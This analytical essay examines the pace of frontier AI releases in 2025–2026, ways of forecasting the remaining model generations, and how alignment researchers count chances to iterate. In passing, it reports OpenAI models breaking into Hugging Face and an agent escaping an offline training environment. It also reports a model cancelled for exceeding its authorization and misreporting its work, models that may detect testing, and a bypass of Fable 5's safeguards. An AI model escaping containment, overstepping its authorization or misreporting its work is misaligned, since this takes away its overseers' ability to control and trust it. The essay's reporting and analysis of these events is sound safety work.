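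Four developers launched models in the first three days of September 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google released Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. According to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), Altman told CNBC that day that all the companies were iterating faster, partly because everyone had returned from summer holidays.

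The holiday explanation fits August 2026, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic launched a flagship, but not August 2025, when both launched one in the first week.

Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that the timing of the September launches was no coincidence. Developers are competing for the same customers' budgets and want to show that they are keeping up. Noah Faro of the finance start-up Farsight said that companies can guess rivals' plans from the supply of cloud computing, and that news travels quickly in the industry.

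The launch dates modestly support this. From January 2025 to November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic launched flagships within three days of each other four times. If their 12 and 13 launches were scattered at random over those 699 days, the expected number of such pairs would be about 1.6, and the chance of four or more would be about 7%.

Moving a launch forward in response to a rival doesn't by itself shorten the average interval, however. If a company launches one model ten days early and changes nothing else, the interval before that launch shrinks by ten days and the next one grows by ten. Competition shortens the average only if companies put more resources into development or divide their progress into smaller releases.

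The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 AI model after ‘code red’ to counter Google competition* reports that Altman issued a "code red" in early December 2025, pausing non-core projects and moving staff to speed up development. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 appears to have had a new base model, which OpenAI could hardly have pretrained and finished in that time. Google's launch therefore probably affected GPT-5.2's release date more than its development.

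Planned stock-market listings give companies another reason to launch often. Sullivan quotes Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying that AI companies time releases to protect market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, which collects financial data, said OpenAI and Anthropic must show investors that their spending produces repeatable results rather than a single success. He also asked whether faster releases bring lasting revenue or just shorten each model's useful life.

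Stock-market listings could explain the timing of some launches in late 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's listing. But listings are a weak explanation for the longer trend, because OpenAI had already doubled its flagship launches in 2025 and by November 2026 had postponed its own listing until the following year.

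### Mollick's inference from faster shipping

Mollick (2026) proposed a different cause, reasoning that if AI can improve itself even slightly, the companies that benefit should ship models and products faster. He believed this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at other labs, including some that had seemed to be catching up a year earlier.

SwiftAlerts describes how AI models could help build their successors without changing their own weights. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, a programming tool, to write the software that trains and tests the next Claude, and OpenAI uses its own tool, Codex, similarly. Each release gives the staff better tools for building the next one.

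SwiftAlerts cautioned that the pattern doesn't prove the cause. More funding, a larger staff, better management or a decision to ship more often would also raise the number of releases. Arnal Dayaratna of the research firm IDC, quoted by Sullivan, questioned whether the labs were seeing real self-improvement yet. He attributed any acceleration to a better understanding of what customers want and to pressure from open-source developers.

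Faster releases are weak evidence for self-improvement, because they would be likely even without it. To use invented numbers, if they had a 90% chance with self-improvement and a 60% chance without it, observing them would multiply the odds of self-improvement by only 1.5. The multiplier stays small whenever ordinary causes would also make faster releases likely.

The contrast between labs was the more informative part of Mollick's argument, since every lab faces competition. But the contrast didn't last long, because Google launched models more often from July, and Meta followed Muse Spark with version 1.1 on 9 July, according to the newsletter codingwithroby, and version 1.3 on 2 September. Mollick could reply that Google and Meta had also begun to benefit from AI-assisted development, but then his argument would have no comparison group.

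Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides more direct evidence. It reports that code merged per engineer stayed flat until 2024, began to climb in 2025 and rose more steeply in 2026. Anthropic's flagship launches also increased slightly in 2025 and much more in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

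In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Even if staff worked four times as fast, that would probably not explain the whole change in Anthropic's releases. The average gap between its flagships fell from 156 days in 2024 to 39 in 2026, a quarter as long. Suppose staff work takes up half of the interval, and training runs and tests that AI doesn't shorten take up the rest. Making staff work four times as fast would then cut the interval to 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 62.5% of its original length, which is about 98 days. A fourfold gain would cut it to 39 days only if it applied to every stage.

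This calculation treats the stages as happening one after another. A company with more staff and chips could also develop several models in parallel and launch more often, even if each model took as long as before.

In a footnote to OpenAI's post on log-perplexity, the company's Pachocki attributes the sharp improvement in pretraining in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. He adds that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

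His statement is the best available evidence of what caused that improvement, because he can see how OpenAI built the models. But it is about how well base models predict code, not how often OpenAI launches products. AI tools might save more time in post-training, testing and product work than in pretraining research.

OpenAI's growing use of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, has had no obvious effect on its launch dates. According to OpenAI figures that Sullivan cites, before June 2026 the company's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 days for every eight-hour day of human work. Yet the last three gaps between OpenAI's flagship releases were 64, 69 and 75 days.

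The agents' contribution may take longer to reach a public release, and OpenAI's pauses could have hidden it. A change may still be coming. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

### Training pauses and a government suspension

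In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing. As a result, OpenAI slowed frontier model development in August. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

GPT-6 Astra launched six days after that run began, so the August pause probably affected later models more than Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested that Astra might be OpenAI's last major model for a while. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI had already fallen behind its rivals' pace. Anthropic had launched two flagships, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, between GPT-5.6 and Astra.

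OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent in a supposedly offline training environment reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then used teams of agents to look for escape routes and fixed the weaknesses they found. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. OpenAI resumed training without internet access and intends to keep it blocked until it has adequate safeguards.

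OpenAI kept launching models in September while its most advanced training was paused. It released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, which was possible because it had already trained them. Launch dates alone would therefore have made that fortnight look unusually busy.

If the September pause delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by its full 11 days, the gap before that model would have been 64 days without the pause, instead of 75. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 was also 64 days.

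Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. codingwithroby reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and that their report had reached the government.

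Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the suspension at 18 days, while codingwithroby puts it at 19. The controls ended on 30 June, and users regained access on 1 July.

The suspension didn't change Fable 5's launch date, but it reduced the time people had to use the model before the next one launched. Opus 5 launched 45 days after Fable 5, which was available for about 26 of those days. Anthropic continued to release other models, and launched Sonnet 5 on the day the controls ended.

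The US order restricting Anthropic's advanced AI models may have slowed development too. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. If Claude speeds up these employees' work, losing access to the company's best models would have slowed them down.

### Cancelled releases

OpenAI decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro after missing a planned June launch.

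Each cancellation left one long gap where there might have been two shorter ones. The table shows what the gaps would have been if the cancelled model had launched in its planned month and the next model's launch date had stayed the same.

| Cancelled model | Planned month | Actual gap | First gap without the cancellation | Second gap without the cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | June 2026 | 223 days | 102 to 131 days | 92 to 121 days |
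| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | 75 days | 28 to 58 days | 17 to 47 days |

In both cases, the cancellation doubled the average gap. The Google figures count only its top tier, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI figures may overstate the effect, because OpenAI might have waited longer to launch GPT-6.2 Astra if it had already released GPT-6.1 Astra.

A model can include work done for a cancelled predecessor. Some of GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement over GPT-6 Astra may have come from GPT-6.1 Astra, an unreleased model in which OpenAI staff had found a fault. The public would see the two updates as one larger step after a longer wait.

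Launch dates can also make development look faster than it was. GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 by 69 days, but OpenAI said Astra combined "years of research and big bets", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. Companies work on several models at once, so the time between two launches can be much shorter than the time either model took to develop.

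A delay distorts the intervals between releases only when its length changes from one model to the next. If OpenAI added 20 days of safety testing to every future release, the first interval would grow by 20 days and later intervals would be unaffected. If it later dropped the extra testing, one interval would shrink by 20 days, and OpenAI would appear to have sped up even though it was not developing models any faster.

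## Estimating how many generations remain

The number of generations still to come before a given date is roughly N = T / g, where T is the time left and g is the usual gap between releases. With 15 months left and a new generation every 12 months, N is 1.25. The estimate depends heavily on which releases count as new generations and on whether g stays constant or keeps shrinking.

### If the gap stays the same

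The formula treats the latest generation as if it had launched today. If e days have passed since that launch, the number of launches due before the date is (T + e) / g, rounded down. The correction hardly matters for flagships that arrive every few weeks, but it can add a whole generation when gaps are long. GPT-6 Astra was 89 days old on 1 December 2026. With 12-month gaps, including those 89 days raises the number of successors due between then and October 2028 from one to two.

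The obvious choice for g is the average of past gaps. The table compares it with two alternatives, repeating the last gap and repeating the last change between gaps. Each forecast is for the launch of the next whole-number GPT, made on the day the previous one launched and using only the gaps known by then.

| Forecasting method | GPT-5 (actual: August 2025) | GPT-6 (actual: September 2026) | GPT-7 |
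|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier gaps | March 2025, 133 days too early | October 2027, 397 days too late | July 2028 |
| Same gap as last time | December 2025, 143 days too late | January 2028, 485 days too late | September 2027 |
| Same ratio between gaps as last time | April 2029, 1,341 days too late | August 2027, 362 days too late | February 2027 |

In March 2023, the two known gaps, 469 and 1,020 days, averaged 745 days. A forecast based on that average put GPT-5 only about four months too early, which was partly luck because the two gaps were so different. In August 2025, the average rose to 789 days, and the forecast for GPT-6 was 13 months too late, an error slightly longer than the 392-day gap itself.

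Repeating the last gap was less accurate than using the average both times. Repeating the last ratio was slightly closer for GPT-6 but missed GPT-5 by more than three and a half years. The three methods now give release dates for GPT-7 ranging from February 2027 to July 2028. Two forecasts per method are too few to show which is most accurate, but an error of about a year is normal for this series.

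### If the gap keeps shrinking

Suppose each gap is r times as long as the one before it, and the next gap is g₁. The following gaps are then r × g₁, r² × g₁ and so on, and the next N generations take

g₁ × (1 − rᴺ) / (1 − r)

in total. When r is below 1, rᴺ approaches 0 as N grows, so all future gaps put together last only g₁ / (1 − r). After that, the formula has no answer for how many generations have arrived, because infinitely many have.

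OpenAI's last two gaps between whole-number GPT releases were 877 and 392 days, so r is about 0.45. If r stayed constant, the next gap would be 175 days and GPT-7 would launch in late February 2027, followed by GPT-8 in mid-May, GPT-9 in mid-June and GPT-10 in early July. GPT-14 would launch about 15 hours after GPT-13. All future gaps would add up to 317 days, so OpenAI would have launched infinitely many generations by mid-July 2027.

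No company could do this, since training and testing a model take time. The date at which the gaps run out is also extremely unstable:

| Series | Last two gaps, in days | r | When the gaps run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 877, 392 | 0.45 | July 2027 |
| GPT, as of August 2025 | 1,020, 877 | 0.86 | April 2040 |
| GPT, if GPT-4.5 had been named GPT-5 | 716, 553 | 0.77 | October 2031 |
| Claude | 444, 383 | 0.86 | January 2033 |
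| Gemini | 342, 316 | 0.92 | April 2037 |

The launch of GPT-6 Astra alone moved OpenAI's date forward by almost 13 years. Renaming GPT-4.5 would move it back by more than four years, even if every launch date stayed the same. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each took 10 to 13 months to reach their latest whole-number version, yet their dates are up to a decade apart because the calculation mostly reflects the length of the interval before that one.

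Assuming a minimum gap between releases makes the predicted number of generations finite, but the forecast is still unreliable. If OpenAI could never launch whole-number versions less than 30 days apart, the shrinking series would give 11 more generations by March 2028. With a minimum of 90 days, it would give five. Nobody knows the minimum, so the result would depend largely on the forecaster's guess.

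A famous forecast of this kind has expired. *Doomsday*, a 1960 article in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted a curve to two thousand years of human population estimates. The growth rate in its equation rises with the population, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. This is the same series with r at about 0.5. On that curve, the population approaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date chosen partly as a joke.

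World population was still slightly ahead of von Foerster's curve in the mid-1990s, about halfway between the curve's publication and the date it predicted. Growth then fell far behind the curve. It failed even though it had fitted well for decades after publication and was based on far more data than two gaps between GPT models.

### When a shrinking gap would have a cause

Some arguments for ever-faster AI progress are based on a mechanism rather than on past release dates. Segreto argues that halving the time between releases again would require a new cause, such as faster training runs or automated AI research.

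Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes how the second of these could work. A more capable model does more of the research, and the added research effort produces a still more capable model. He asks whether this loop would keep accelerating even if developers got no more computing power.

If each capability step makes research s times as fast, but the next step needs d times as much research, the next gap is d / s times the last, so r in the formula equals d / s. The gaps shrink only while s is larger than d. For example, if s is 1.5 and d is 1.2, r is 0.8. If new ideas become harder to find and d rises to 1.6, the gaps start to lengthen, even though AI speeds up research as much as before.

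The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure for the near-doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

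Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR compared only two periods and found one change of pace, which can't show that another will follow. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

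Small differences in the assumed curve greatly change forecasts based on METR's time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of such forecasts. People disagree about how far the trend should bend upwards as models improve, so their predictions differ vastly.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that benchmark curves describe real work at all. He finds that the length of research tasks OpenAI's models could complete inside the company at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

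A feedback loop is a much better reason than two launch dates to expect shorter gaps. But it implies faster gains in capability, which a developer could turn into larger releases instead of more frequent ones, so it doesn't justify applying r = 0.45 to version numbers.

### Counting to March 2028 and October 2032

Two dates serve as examples. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reports that OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In July 2026, the question list on Metaculus, a forecasting site, showed October 2032 as the median forecast date for the first general AI system. From 1 December 2026, there are 456 days to the start of March 2028 and 2,131 to the start of October 2032.

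The table uses constant gaps and doesn't round the results down, so a value below 1 means part of a step.

| What counts as a generation | Assumed gap | By March 2028 | By October 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold increase in training compute | 2.9 years | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Capability gain the size of GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 1.5 to 1.7 years | 0.7 to 0.8 | 3.4 to 4.0 |
| Whole-number release | 12 months | 1.2 | 5.8 |
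| Apparent new base model at OpenAI | 133 to 254 days | 1.8 to 3.4 | 8 to 16 |
| Flagship from one developer | 35 to 50 days | 9 to 13 | 43 to 61 |

Between now and March 2028, one developer could therefore launch about a dozen flagships without completing a step as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The flagship count is more than 20 times the compute count for either date.

The 12-month figure for whole-number releases is the average of the latest gaps at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's own average since GPT-2 is 690 days, which would put GPT-7, its next whole-number release, after March 2028. The flagship range is also approximate. OpenAI's average gap of 57 days in 2026 would give 8 flagships by the first date and 37 by the second.

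The compute row assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year. Its estimate of 0.4 hundredfold steps by March 2028 is probably too low, because it starts a new step in December 2026 even though the step that began with GPT-4 may still be unfinished. OpenAI will finish that step before March 2028 if it completes a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027, the earliest year Josh You gave for one in Transformer, and launches the model promptly.

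The lower counts in the capability row use Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year. The upper counts use 16.4 points a year, which iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports as the pace since August 2025 on an internal OpenAI version of the index.

Anthropic may be moving faster than either. It had been gaining 13.6 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If METR's 1.9-fold speed-up also applied to that rate, and lasted, a step would take about 11 months, giving 1.3 steps by March 2028 and 6.2 by October 2032.

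The arrival date of general AI is even less certain than the gaps between generations. Anthony (2020) posed the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Metaculus, and users have revised their forecast ever since. In October 2025, the median was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. At one whole-number generation a year, that range covers from about 2 to more than 18 generations. By March 2026, the median had moved to September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

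Forecasts can also change much faster than new models launch. In response to METR's findings, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Lifland's own median had been around 2030, according to a quote in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Moving the forecast at least two years earlier lowers the estimate of remaining flagships by 15 to 21, more than any plausible correction to the gap between flagships would.

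### What people count when they say there is time to iterate

Alignment researchers often argue about how many chances they will have to find and fix mistakes, but they rarely say what counts as a chance. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, as saying that developers "can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". They can do that in every release with new post-training, so by his argument each flagship release, or even each point release, could count as a chance.

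The same article quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another alignment researcher, who thinks people can fail at alignment many times and still recover. He gives three reasons why no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage: new models need a lot of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been extremely smooth. The first two reasons are about large training runs, which suggests counting base models. Based on the table's figures, OpenAI would introduce only two or three more base models by March 2028, so "many times" is doubtful by that count, though it is true of releases.

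A participant in the Alignment Forum discussion of *sharp left turn discourse an opinionated review* makes a similar argument. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that had kept it aligned. The participant expects developers to gain experience with each generation and add whatever they find missing to the training data or the model's written specification. He says this depends on no leap in capability being too large, and concedes that self-improving AI could invalidate the argument.

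He relies on two counting rules. Developers can correct training data at every post-training round, but they need a capability measure to tell whether the leap to the next model is small enough. Thirteen flagships that each gain two points are very different from 12 that gain nothing and a thirteenth that gains 26.

A critic in that discussion restated the argument, uncharitably by his own account, as the claim that no sharp left turn will ever happen because none has happened yet. More generations without a failure are some evidence of safety, but how much depends on whether those models had the ability that would have caused the failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of the field's optimism, still fears that developers won't have enough time to iterate before AI reaches general human ability.

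### Which rule fits which purpose

New base models are probably the best thing to count for someone worried about unprecedented behaviours. OpenAI's post on log-perplexity argues that surprising abilities arise mainly when base models get better at predicting text, and that post-training then draws them out. On this view, several releases from one base model are repeated observations of the same underlying system, so GPT-4o and the four later models that seem to share its base would count as one trial.

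A new base model that predicts no better than its predecessor might bring few surprises, so the size of the improvement matters as well. OpenAI expects new capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. If GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.76 and OpenAI keeps to the steep 2026 trend that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted, a model will reach that range in April or May 2027. On their slower, earlier trend, no model would reach it until at least August 2029.

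Extending the steep line to October 2032 is useless because it would reach zero, an impossible score, in 2031. When a measure has a limit, extrapolating a constant rate can fail as badly as extrapolating a shrinking gap.

OpenAI also expects current alignment audits to become less reliable in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them. Existing tests may therefore work worst for the launch that most needs them. A safety team preparing for that launch has perhaps one or two new base models to practise on, however many point releases come out in between.

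Counting base models would still miss some new behaviours, possibly including o1's reasoning. Capability steps are a better unit to count when tracking dangers such as automated hacking, which depend on what the finished product can do.

Under a capability rule, the number of remaining steps may not depend on the pace of progress. If a dangerous ability lies 24 points ahead and each step is 12 points, two steps remain whether they take four years or one. Faster progress only leaves researchers less time to study each step. T / g gives more steps for a faster pace only because it holds the date fixed, but the date for automated research would surely move closer if models improved faster.

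Flagships are the right unit to count for methods that developers can retest after every round of post-training. These include filters that block dangerous requests, training that teaches a model when to refuse, and monitors that read its reasoning. A change in post-training can break any of them, so each release tests them even if it uses an old base model. With 9 to 13 flagships before March 2028, a developer could learn much about which of these methods keep working.

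However, treating those tests as independent would seriously understate the risk of missing a flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that each trial has a 20% chance of exposing a particular flaw. After 13 independent trials, the chance of having missed it is 0.8¹³, or about 5%. If the flaw shows only when the base model changes, and the 13 flagships use three base models, the chance is 0.8³, or about 51%.

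Researchers also need time to use what they learn. If testing a model, understanding a failure and fixing it takes c days, and each attempt builds on the last, the number of usable trials is T divided by the larger of g and c. If c is 281 days, which is typical of the studies in Iacono's audit, outside researchers could complete one full cycle by March 2028 and seven by October 2032, and more frequent launches would not add any. A developer's internal team that needed 90 days per cycle could complete five and 23 by the same dates.

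Developers can shorten c by assigning more people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that staff time recorded on safety and alignment work rose 77% from January to September 2026. AI agents may help less with this than with other work. According to iXBT, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 29% of those that involved building environments to train and evaluate models. If that difference persists, AI will shorten the gap between launches faster than the time needed to test each model.
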